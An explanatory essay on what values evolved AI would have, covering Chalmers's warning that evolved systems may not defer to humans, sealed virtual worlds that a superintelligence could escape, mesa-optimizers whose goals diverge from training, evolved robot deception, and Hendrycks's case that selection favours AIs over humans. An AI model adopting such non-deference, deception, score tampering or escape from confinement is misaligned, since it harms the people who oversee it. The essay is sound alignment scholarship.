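# What values would AI have if it were designed by evolution?

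## What Chalmers warned about evolved AI

Artificial evolution, which is modeled on Darwin's theory, is a way of making computer programs without working out in advance how they should do their job. An engineer starts with a population of varied candidates, keeps the more successful ones, copies them with small changes and repeats the process many times. If this ever produced a machine as intelligent as a person, nobody would have written that machine's goals into it. This raises the questions of what those goals would be and whether they would leave any room for people.

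The earliest precursor of this question is "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper essay by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler argued that machines were going through a kind of evolution, far faster than animals had, and would one day be to people what people are to horses and dogs. Half in jest, he supposed that they would treat the people who depended on them rather well, and then urged his readers to destroy every machine.

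The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, addressed the question in two sentences of a 59-page paper from 2010. They need some background, because the paper is mostly about something else.

### The intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one and intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. The statistician I. J. Good had set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task will also be better at designing machines, and will design ones more capable than itself.

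Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a disaster, a lack of will or a deliberate effort prevents it.

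The last step rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. The first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin. If that extra intelligence makes it better by the same proportion at designing intelligent systems, it can build a successor that exceeds it by the same margin, and so on. He admits that the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, even an endless series of generations would raise intelligence by only a little over a fifth in total.

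Evolution comes in at the middle step of Chalmers's argument, from AI to AI+. He calls a method of making AI extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behavior, has a similar problem, because past a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Artificial evolution is more promising, because whoever evolves a human-level AI can probably get beyond human level by improving the algorithm or running it for longer.

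He also used evolution as evidence that AI is possible. Natural evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it much faster.

The paper takes up the values of these systems much later, and it helps to put the two discussions side by side.

| Route to AI | Extendible? | What settles the system's values |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Not clearly, on its own | The human original |
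| Direct programming | Yes | The programmer, who can write them in |
| Machine learning | Yes | Training, which the designer steers by rewarding certain actions |
| Artificial evolution | Yes | Selection, which the designer steers by favoring certain actions |

Emulation gives the most familiar values but the least room for growth. Direct programming would allow both growth and control, but Chalmers doubts that anyone will reach AI that way. That leaves learning and evolution, where designers have indirect control over the outcome.

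### One cycle of artificial evolution

A simple example shows how indirect this is. Suppose an engineer wants a program that makes a simulated four-legged robot walk. The program is a list of numbers that set the timing and force of each leg.

The engineer first creates variation by filling a hundred such lists with random numbers. Most of these robots fall over. The computer runs each program for a minute and records how many meters the robot covers. That measurement is the fitness function, a score written by a designer to determine which programs the computer copies. In one common scheme, a program's expected number of copies is its score divided by the average score. If the average is three meters, a program that walks six meters leaves two copies on average, and one that falls over at the start leaves none. The computer makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes splicing two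 programs together, and repeats the cycle with the new hundred.

Small advantages compound quickly under this rule. If a variant begins as one program in a thousand and scores 10% higher than all the others, its numbers grow by 10% per generation relative to the rest. It makes up more than half of the population after 73 generations, assuming nothing else changes and luck plays no part.

The engineer specifies a score but never a way of walking, so any set of numbers that earns a high score will do, including one that gets the robot across the floor by a method nobody had in mind. The computer copies the programs, so they can multiply without wanting anything.

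The same process can run without a score. If programs are left alone in a simulated world where each can copy itself once it has gathered enough of some resource, those that are good at gathering and copying will become common, whatever else they do. This is uncontrolled selection, because nobody sets a criterion. Selection with a score is designer-controlled, because people set the criterion and do the copying. Chalmers does not distinguish between the two, and his warning reads differently depending on which one the reader has in mind.

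### The two sentences

Chalmers gives the warning in the paper's sixth section, which covers what he calls internal constraints, the limits designers place on an AI's makeup rather than on its contact with the outside world. He uses "values" loosely for an AI's goals, desires and preferences, and concedes that applying such words to a machine may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

Chalmers writes that when designers use learning or evolution, they do not directly control the system's final state and can influence it only through the starting state, the algorithm and the process that follows. He finds the evolutionary case "particularly worrying", because systems that evolved by maximizing their own chances of reproduction are "not especially likely to defer to other species such as ourselves". But he adds that designers still have "at least some control", because they can select for certain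 sorts of action and so produce systems disposed to act in those ways. He does not ask how much a system's good behavior under selection would reveal about its values.

Chalmers claims less than the common gloss that evolved AI would value survival and reproduction over benevolence. He uses maximizing reproduction to describe how the systems came about, and he does not say that they want it. A creature descended from successful reproducers can have other goals, as people who use contraception do. His word "defer" also means something different from being benevolent, since a benevolent machine might overrule people for their own good and an obedient one might not care about them at all. By "not especially likely", he means that this kind of evolution gives designers no particular reason to expect deference, which does not imply that they should expect hostility.

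The weak claim, that there is no reason to expect deference, is still enough for Chalmers's purposes, because he argues a page later that an AI+ could do terrible harm without being hostile. In his view, if it valued scientific progress and were merely neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

Chalmers argues for the intelligence explosion in numbered premises, but he doesn't present his warning about evolved AI that way. In numbered premises, the warning might look like this.

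1. People may reach AI or AI+ by artificial evolution. (Defended, through the argument from natural evolution and the point about extendible methods.)
2. The designers of an evolved system control its final state only indirectly. (Stated without argument, but close to true by definition.)
3. When systems evolve by maximizing their chances of reproduction, they end up with the dispositions that served reproduction. (Undefended, and only implied.)
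4. Deferring to another species is not especially likely to be one of those dispositions. (Undefended.)
5. So systems that evolved in this way are not especially likely to defer to humans. (From 3 and 4.)
6. By selecting for certain actions, designers can produce systems disposed to act in those ways. (Undefended.)
7. A powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values, or with values merely neutral about human existence, would be a disaster by human standards. (Supported by the example about science.)

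The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The premise is plausible for animals in the wild, where giving way to another species usually means losing food or territory, but not for the robots in the example. A program there leaves copies if and only if the engineer's score favors it, so if the engineer scored deference, deferring would maximize its chances of reproduction. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable under uncontrolled selection but can be plainly false when a designer controls selection, where premise 6 applies instead. The two sentences make more sense as remarks about these two arrangements than as a rule and a softening of it, so much depends on which arrangement future AI developers would use.

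Chalmers observes that commercial, intellectual or military competition may push developers to ignore constraints on design, but he largely sets such practical matters aside. Thirteen years later, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks based an entire argument on this kind of competition.

Chalmers's advice in the paper is correspondingly general. He would prefer human-based AI, meaning emulated or enhanced human brains, because such systems would probably share people's basic values, including their flaws, which people at least understand. He grants that other research programs may well produce AI first and that deterring them is probably unrealistic. A footnote condenses his recommendations into seven maxims, none of which is to avoid artificial evolution. The first two are to build human-based AI if possible and otherwise to give AI human-friendly values. The others are to make early systems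 averse to creating successors, go slowly, build AI in virtual worlds, give it no way out of them, and let in as little information as possible.

### The talk behind the paper

That omission is less surprising given the paper's origin. *David Chalmers - The Singularity* (2010), a post on the blog Integral Options, reproduces Chalmers's note announcing the paper as "a written version of the talk" he had given at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. In the talk, Chalmers had favored the evolutionary route.

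David Wood (2009) wrote up Chalmers's talk the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*. By Wood's account, Chalmers went through four ways of improving intelligence. He called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and said brain emulation could not be extended. Beside the fourth, simulated evolution, he had put the words "where my money is". Chalmers presented evolving AI inside a sealed virtual world as both the safest and the most plausible route. People would watch the world's inhabitants, who would have no way to learn about the people watching them.

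According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the plan also called for the designers to adjust the simulated world so that it favored pro-human traits and drove anti-human tendencies to extinction. This is a bolder version of premise 6 than anything in the paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the sealed world. If the inhabitants must never learn that humans exist, they can't show any attitude toward humans for selection to favor or eliminate. The designers could favor agents that are gentle with one another, or that defer to some simulated stand-in, but they would then have to hope that the habit carried over to humans, whom the agents had never met. Martin Budden, a reader who commented under Wood's account, wrote that an intelligence that evolved in confinement would probably see people as jailers, whereas one that evolved in contact with them might regard them with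 some affection, as rather dim-witted parents.

Chalmers repeated the talk that autumn at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Richard Brown, in *The Singularity and Simulation*, found its general argument very persuasive. He summarized the case for evolution as the idea that if nature could produce intelligence by chance alone, adding "a little intelligent design" should work better.

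The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who also heard the talk there, thought it dreadful. One of his many complaints was that the part about simulated evolution failed to distinguish between natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. This is a good objection, though Pigliucci did not develop it and the tone of his review makes it easy to dismiss. It applies to Brown's summary, which describes a process with a designer, unlike natural evolution. The difference may not matter much for whether evolution can produce intelligence, but it matters a great deal for what the resulting systems would value, because in artificial selection somebody chooses which traits are rewarded.

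Chalmers is more careful in the paper than he seems to have been in the talk. He defines AI+ and AI++, which, according to Pigliucci, he had declined to do in person. He now treats evolution as one of several routes he does not rule out, and no longer as the most likely one. He calls the sealed world "an unattainable ideal" because a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly manage it, though he still recommends virtual worlds for the early stages. He reduces the scheme for driving anti-human traits to extinction to the single sentence about selecting for certain sorts of action. The sentence about deference, which appears in neither Wood's account nor the one in Popular Science, comes just before it.

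### The reply of 2012

Two years later the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, ran 26 commentaries on it, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). In the reply he again put less weight on evolution, this time as evidence that AI is possible.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised one of the doubts that influenced Chalmers. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it has appeared on only a handful of planets. Anyone who asks the question must live on one of those planets, so evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that engineers could repeat it. Chalmers thought there were partial answers. For instance, a kind of intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, which suggests that it is not so hard to evolve. Arkady Plotnitsky raised a different doubt, that evolution might depend on more complexity than anyone could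 reproduce in the time available. Chalmers replied that an artificial process need not retrace natural history and could reach intelligence by another path. But he concluded that it was probably best to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and rely mainly on brain emulation. This weakens one of the arguments for premise 1 but does not affect the other premises.

Chalmers does not return to evolved values when his reply discusses how people should handle an intelligence explosion. He remarks that this was among the areas where his original article said the least, and that most of the commentaries did not engage with him on it in depth. He discusses Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny" that would hold back other advanced AI, and Roman Yampolskiy's analysis of how to confine an AI. He comes closest to the subject in his answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested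 that contracts and law could manage relations between people and machines, much as they do between generations. Chalmers objects that AI+ systems might have little reason to respect human law, so the outcome would depend on whether their values fell "within an appropriate range". He does not say whether artificial evolution would make that harder to achieve.

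## How selection shapes what an evolved agent values

Premise 3 of Chalmers's warning, as reconstructed above, is that systems evolved by maximizing their chances of reproduction end up with the dispositions that served reproduction. This is close to a truism about how the systems behave, but it is often wrong about what they want.

An agent's motives affect how many copies it leaves only through the behavior they produce in its environment. If two sets of motives produce the same behavior in every environment the population meets, they have the same fitness and selection cannot favor either, though they may produce very different behavior elsewhere. Selection therefore favors whatever motives led to successful behavior in the environments the population met, and these need not include a desire for fitness itself.

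### Appetite and parental care

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that an organism acts out the traits that helped its ancestors reproduce and does not itself aim at reproduction. The usual example is food. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. Our taste buds haven't changed since, but ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors could find, and people eat it even when it harms them. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

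The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that taste buds do not work to maximize fitness. If they did, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Anyone who has tried to diet knows that this doesn't happen.

Parental care works the same way. A reed warbler feeds whatever chick gapes in its nest, and for most of the species' history that chick was usually its own. When a cuckoo lays an egg there, the young cuckoo pushes out the warbler's eggs, and the warbler keeps feeding it until it is several times the warbler's size. Human parents love adopted children without calculating whether they share genes. Care spread because it usually helped the carer's own offspring, but parents can care about the young they raise without needing to care about spreading their genes. So an evolved agent can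 sincerely care about others, including creatures that played no part in its evolution.

A direct desire for descendants would be hard for most animals to use. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes this problem for simulated animals. If the only reward is a surviving child, an animal must do many unrewarded things correctly before it gets any signal, so it learns very slowly. Hunger provides a signal several times a day. It also leaves open how the animal gets food. The blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution gave him hunger but left him to work out that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge.

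In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested how far a useful motive can differ from fitness. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to prefer those that brought reward. Each agent had a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every situation and so acts like inborn likes and dislikes. The researchers defined fitness separately, as a score for an agent's whole lifetime. The best reward function is the one that gives the agents learning from it the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

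In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every moment it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone made thirst unpleasant. The strength of the dislike also mattered, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents drank when they should have been eating.

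In a second experiment, the food was hidden in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box rewarding in its own right. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which would have looked like play to an observer. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it.

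Singh and colleagues searched through the possibilities one by one, so these results show which motives do best under a given criterion, but not whether evolution would find them. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) instead let a population evolve without a fitness function. Their simulated animals were more likely to die when they were old or short of energy, and more likely to have a child when they had plenty of energy. Each child inherited its parent's rewards for eating and moving, with small random changes, and learned from those rewards during its life.

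The animals evolved a liking for food, as expected. They also evolved a mild dislike of movement, which makes sense because movement uses energy. But sometimes they evolved a strong liking for movement instead, which could make them too active and bad at foraging. Premise 3 is therefore too strict, even under uncontrolled selection. Evolved agents have motives that were good enough for their ancestors to reproduce, but some of those motives may always have been a hindrance.

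### Two ways of getting copied

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, such as the one for the walking robot, the computer does the copying. Suppose one of the hundred robot programs also had a drive to reproduce. It could not copy itself during its minute on the simulated floor, because it would have no instruction for doing so and no contact with the program that makes the copies. Trying would take effort away from walking, so it would cover less ground and the computer would copy it less often. A fear of death would be equally useless, since the trial ends after a minute whatever the robot does.

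This changes if the candidate is intelligent enough to understand the procedure. A program that wanted copies of itself, and knew how the computer allocated them, would have good reason to walk as far as it could. It might score as well as a program that simply liked walking. The genetic algorithm would still give no advantage to the desire for copies, but it would no longer penalize that desire.

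The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to simulate evolution without scoring the organisms. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that when a simulator copies the organisms, it must also contain the rule for choosing among them, and the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". He therefore wrote a program that copied itself and put it into a simulated computer called Tierra. He used a simulated computer partly for safety, because self-copying programs that evolved in the code of real computers might become viruses that nobody could remove.

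Tierra's programs shared a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray's original program, the ancestor, was 80 instructions long. It found the addresses of its beginning and end and subtracted them to get its length. It then reserved a free stretch of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy ran as a separate program, and all the programs took turns on the processor. Programs could not overwrite each other's memory, but they could read and run each other's instructions.

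When the memory was about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs. It generally deleted older programs first, and it deleted those that kept making errors sooner. Variation came from random changes, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

The ancestor's descendants filled the memory after the system had executed about 400,000 instructions. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind arose from a single altered bit, which turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but when one of them called the missing routine, the system searched nearby memory for a match, found one in a neighboring program and ran it.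 The parasite did its host no direct damage, but it was a formidable competitor because it had so much less to copy.

The parasites could not take over completely because they needed hosts. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's list, and the hosts recovered. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey do. He also found further inventions, none of which he had written.

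| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbor's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own routine, while the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Coexisted with the resistant host by getting around its immunity |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Let a parasite borrow its routine, then kept the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself |
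| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copied itself only when similar programs lay next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other |

Ray still had some influence over what evolved, because he set how much processor time a program received based on its length. He could favor short programs, long ones or neither, and when he favored short ones, small parasites multiplied. Length was easy to favor because the system could count instructions. There is no such measure for the pro-human traits that Chalmers had hoped to favor in his simulated world.

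Chalmers's phrase about systems maximizing their own reproduction fits Tierra much better than it fits a genetic algorithm, because Tierra's programs multiplied by copying themselves, helped by whatever they could get from their neighbors. Ray makes the same distinction, saying that the criterion of success comes from whatever does the copying. He also quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who said that devices that evolve their own criteria would not be useful for people's purposes because those criteria might well diverge from ours. Cariani's remark anticipated Chalmers's worry by about two decades, although Cariani was concerned with usefulness.

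### Persisting, wanting to persist and indifference to humans

An 80-instruction program in Tierra behaves in ways that make its kind persist, but it doesn't want anything. People discussing evolved AI often infer a will to survive from this sort of persistence, and then infer indifference toward people from the will to survive, but each of the three can occur without the others.

Bailey's simulation shows that agents with something like motives can persist without wanting to persist. The agents, which he calls Ents, inherit a set of rewards and learn how to act on them. In one test, the Ents began with a reward for a behavior that harmed them. Over time the rewards changed and the population gave up the behavior, which helped it avoid extinction, although none of the rewards was for survival. Selection only partly explains this change, because an Ent's mother passes on rewards already adjusted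 by her own experience. The population therefore inherits some of what individuals learn, which mostly doesn't happen in animals.

To want to persist, an agent has to represent its own future and prefer futures in which it exists. Uncontrolled selection could favor this desire in creatures clever enough to foresee dangers that hunger and pain don't guard against, but a designer who selects agents by a one-minute walking test would not be favoring it. An intelligent agent might also come to value survival as a means to its other goals, however it was made.

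Indifference to humans comes from their absence in the environment where an agent evolves. Tierra, like Chalmers's sealed world, had no humans in it, so selection could not promote any attitude toward them. An evolved program that designs bridges could be just as indifferent to humans and not care whether anyone switched it off. An agent can also strongly want to live and still care about others, as most people do.

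Chalmers's warning applies to agents that evolved where giving way to humans brought no advantage, even if they have no will to survive. His qualifier "especially" is worth keeping because a disposition that evolved among the agents might extend to people by accident, as a warbler's parental care extends to a cuckoo chick. Still, nobody would want to rely on such an accident.

### Human evolution as a model for trained AI

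Developers can also make an AI system by training a single neural network, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until it does well on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its goal could differ from the training objective as long as pursuing it produced good results during training. They cited humans as a precedent, because evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures that pursue food, sex and status and use contraception.

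The best-known criticism of this precedent is by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly argues against the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while methods for controlling AI stop working, just as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. But he also makes a parallel argument about values.

Pope points out that evolution adjusted genomes, which specify a brain and a way of learning. Each brain then learned from scratch, and most of what it had learned died with it. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. People's values come from this learning, which evolution could influence only indirectly. Training an AI, by contrast, changes the network directly, and developers can inspect the result and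 intervene during training.

Pope also thinks that the ice cream example misdescribes what happened, because evolution didn't train any individual human in the ancestral environment and then release them into the modern one, where they misbehaved. Someone who grows up near an ice cream shop has a brain that learned from ice cream. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs" of the same learning system, so their differences tell us little about how a single trained network will behave in a new situation.

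He argues that a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and then leaving it unsupervised. He compares such a developer to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, whose crash data other carmakers need not study.

Pope's comparison proves less than he wants. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history does not make evolution worthless as evidence about everything else. If a precedent counted only when its exact mechanism recurred, few precedents would count. The argument from Hubinger and colleagues also requires only that several goals could produce the same behavior in training, which Pope's two levels do not rule out. It does not require training to resemble evolution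 in detail. Pope does weaken the case for using how far people have strayed from genetic fitness to predict how far a trained AI is likely to stray from its objective.

Other critics accept the comparison but draw the opposite lesson. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, fitness measures how strongly selection favored a trait and is not what selection targets. Evolution selected people for particular traits and behaviors, and if the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what their makers selected them for. This would reassure a designer who wants exactly the behavior being rewarded, but it would help less if the designer rewards polite answers in the hope of producing goodwill.

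*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a great success by evolution's own measure, because intelligence enormously increased their numbers. It adds that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, the fossil record should contain some that died out for that reason, perhaps along with the ruins of elephant cities. This is a fair reply to the claim that contraception proves evolution failed completely. But only one species has ever built cities, so the absence of such ruins is weak evidence about what usually happens. Birth rates in many rich countries have also fallen below replacement level, so calling the outcome a success seems premature.

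The answer to Chalmers's question depends largely on what artificial evolution selects. If it selects network weights directly and the candidates learn nothing during their lives, there is only one level of optimization, and Pope's objection to the human precedent largely still applies. If it selects learners, as Kanagawa and Doya did, there are two levels. The designer's criterion shapes the inherited rewards, and those rewards shape what each agent learns to want, so the designer influences the agent's values only indirectly. Pope doubts that developers will make much use of this second approach, because it wastes computing power. One method he cites used 10 to 40 times more computation for its inner learning loop than for its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

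## When selection favors selfish behavior and when it favors cooperation

Suppose some AI agents in a population defer to humans and others don't. Whether deference spreads or dies out depends on how many copies each kind leaves and how closely the copies resemble the originals. In the early 1970s, George Price found an equation that separates these two influences.

### The Price equation

Give each agent a number, z, for the trait in question. Here z is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of z is the deferential share of the population. Let w be the agent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average, and let Δz be the average trait of its offspring minus its own. Then, over one generation:

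change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive if agents with the trait leave more offspring than agents without it, and negative if they leave fewer. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. *Price's equation made clear* explains that "transmission" covers every change that selection does not cause. For AI agents, it would include copying errors, later learning and retraining.

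If half of 1,000 agents are deferential with a fitness of 0.9, and the other half are not and have a fitness of 1.1, the deferential agents leave 450 offspring and the others leave 550. If all the offspring have the same trait as their parents, the transmission term is zero and deference falls from 50% to 45%. The covariance of fitness (w) and deference (z) gives the same result. The average of w × z is 0.45, the product of the two averages is 0.5, and the difference is −0.05.

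If designers retrain 110 of the 550 non-deferential offspring (20%) to defer, the selection term is still −0.05, but the transmission term is now +0.11, so deference rises to 56%.

Without retraining, only about 12% of the agents in the example are deferential after ten generations. If designers retrain 20% of the non-deferential agents in every generation, deference eventually takes over, because a non-deferential agent now leaves an average of 0.88 offspring of its own kind and a deferential one leaves 0.9. If they retrain only 10%, non-deferential agents level off at 45% of the population. Deference takes over only if designers retrain more than about 18%, and that threshold would be 50% if non-deferential agents were twice as fit as deferential ones. These results assume that retraining makes agents deferential and doesn't just teach them to look deferential.

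The equation holds by definition, so it doesn't explain where the 0.9 and the 1.1 come from. It also applies to things that aren't alive, and Hendrycks (2023) relies on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* when he applies Darwin's theory to AI. He expects selection to work against agents that put human interests first. But biologists know several ways that helping others can lead to more offspring. Hendrycks reviews them and argues that they would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

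Biologists usually call an act cooperative if it raises the fitness of both parties, and altruistic if it lowers the helper's own. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* uses the terms this way. Hendrycks instead defines selfishness in terms of the information an agent carries. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but he counts her as selfish at the level of information because her death protects relatives who carry much the same genes. He also calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward humans. A population of AIs that are selfish in this sense could therefore contain a great deal of self-sacrifice.

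### Hamilton's rule

The bee's behavior follows a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favors an altruistic act if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper's fitness, b is the benefit to the recipient's, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If an act costs one offspring and gives the recipient three, selection favors doing it for a sibling (1.5 is more than 1) but not for a cousin (0.375 is less than 1). In its most general form, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the rule also covers genetic similarity that doesn't come from family ties.

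Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, but relatedness has to be greater than the ratio. Read literally, his version would favor ruinous sacrifices for strangers. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because an AI and a human share almost none of the relevant information, so their relatedness is close to zero. He points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and nobody would want AIs to treat humans as humans treat cows.

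Between copies of the same model, relatedness (r) could be close to 1, and selection would then favor any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. This is why Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AIs nepotistic. But relatedness is measured relative to the population, so two copies count as close kin only if some of their competitors are not copies of the same model.

### Two experiments with evolved robots

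In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated robots in order to set r, b and c themselves, which is nearly impossible with animals. Groups of eight small robots pushed food items to the white wall of an arena half a meter square. A robot that delivered an item could either keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven split a reward of b. A neural network with 33 connections steered each robot and determined whether it shared, and 33 genes set the strengths of those connections.

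Each population had 200 groups, and each robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its final reward. The researchers created five levels of relatedness by varying the number of clones in a group, and combined them with five cost-to-benefit ratios. They ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

The robots started with random genes, so at first they shared about half of their items. Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others. Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome every time, even though many mutations had large effects and Hamilton's original derivation assumes small ones.

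In one experiment, unrelated robots hardly ever shared, even when the sharer gave up only a hundredth of what the recipient gained. Selection can eliminate a habit that brings nothing back, even if the sacrifice is small. This weakens the hope some people have that a very capable AI would look after humans because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. However, these robots couldn't remember past encounters, so they couldn't repay favors, and nobody rewarded them for generosity.

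In the other experiment, unrelated robots competed for food and evolved to hide where the food was. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only up close. It gained a point for every moment near the food and lost one for every moment near the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the others could see and which did not itself affect its score. Only eight of the ten could feed at once. There were 100 such groups, and the best-scoring 20% of all the robots supplied the genes for the next generation. The researchers ran this for 500 generations in 20 separate lines.

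At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so their blue light was brightest there and showed other robots where the food was. The light was most informative in generation 16. After that, robots that stayed dark while feeding attracted fewer competitors and left more offspring, and from about generation 53 the robots consistently lit up less near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near food.

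The robots never hid the food completely, and 11.2% of them were still lit more than half the time they spent near it. As the light became less informative, it attracted other robots less, so lighting up did a robot less harm and selection against lighting up weakened.

These robots evolved behavior that worked as deception, but they had no idea that other robots could be misled. *After 150 years of watching* suggests that since such simple systems can evolve this behavior, comparisons between species should consider how complex and flexible the deception is, not just whether it occurs.

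The experiments show that selection can produce generosity among clones and secrecy among competing strangers without any agent planning either. They are much weaker evidence about capable agents, which could learn within one lifetime that secrecy benefits them, or could keep sharing because they care about the others. Capable agents might also make agreements, punish cheats or tamper with the score, changing the rewards for each behavior in ways the robots could not.

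### Reciprocity, groups and morality

Unrelated agents can still do well by helping each other if the favor is returned, as in direct reciprocity, where the recipient returns it. In the simplest models, helping is favored if p × b > c, where p is the probability that the two will meet again, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is what the helper gives up. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evolutionary tournaments that included agents based on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Strategies that cooperated with cooperative partners could thrive when each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, but cooperation collapsed when the chance was 75%.

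In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the recipient repays the favor because the helper has a good reputation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives the corresponding condition, q × b > c, where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation. Cooperation can still break down when this condition is met, because agents that help everybody do as well as agents that refuse to help known cheats. The agents that help everybody can therefore spread, and once they are common, cheats can return. Stable norms therefore require agents to withhold help from those with bad reputations, and not to think worse of others for doing so.

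Hendrycks thinks AIs would have good reasons to trade favors with one another, but would have good reasons to trade them with humans only as long as humans had something to offer. He observes that people likewise cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens.

Under group selection, a helpful trait can become less common within every group and still spread overall. Take two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and 20 cheats, the other with 20 cooperators and 80 cheats. In the first group, cooperators leave an average of 1.8 offspring each and cheats leave 2. In the second, cooperators leave 1 and cheats leave 1.2. The cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 20% to 17% in the second. But the first group grows much more, so across both groups their share rises from 50% to about 55%. For this to continue, cooperators have to keep being grouped together, since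 cheats would otherwise take over the first group too.

Competition between groups would favor AIs that help humans only if mixed groups of humans and AIs outperformed groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks doubts that they would once AIs surpass people at everything. He also warns that such competition breeds hostility toward outsiders, who would include humans if AIs formed their own groups. Chimpanzees, for example, are often kind within their own troop and vicious to others.

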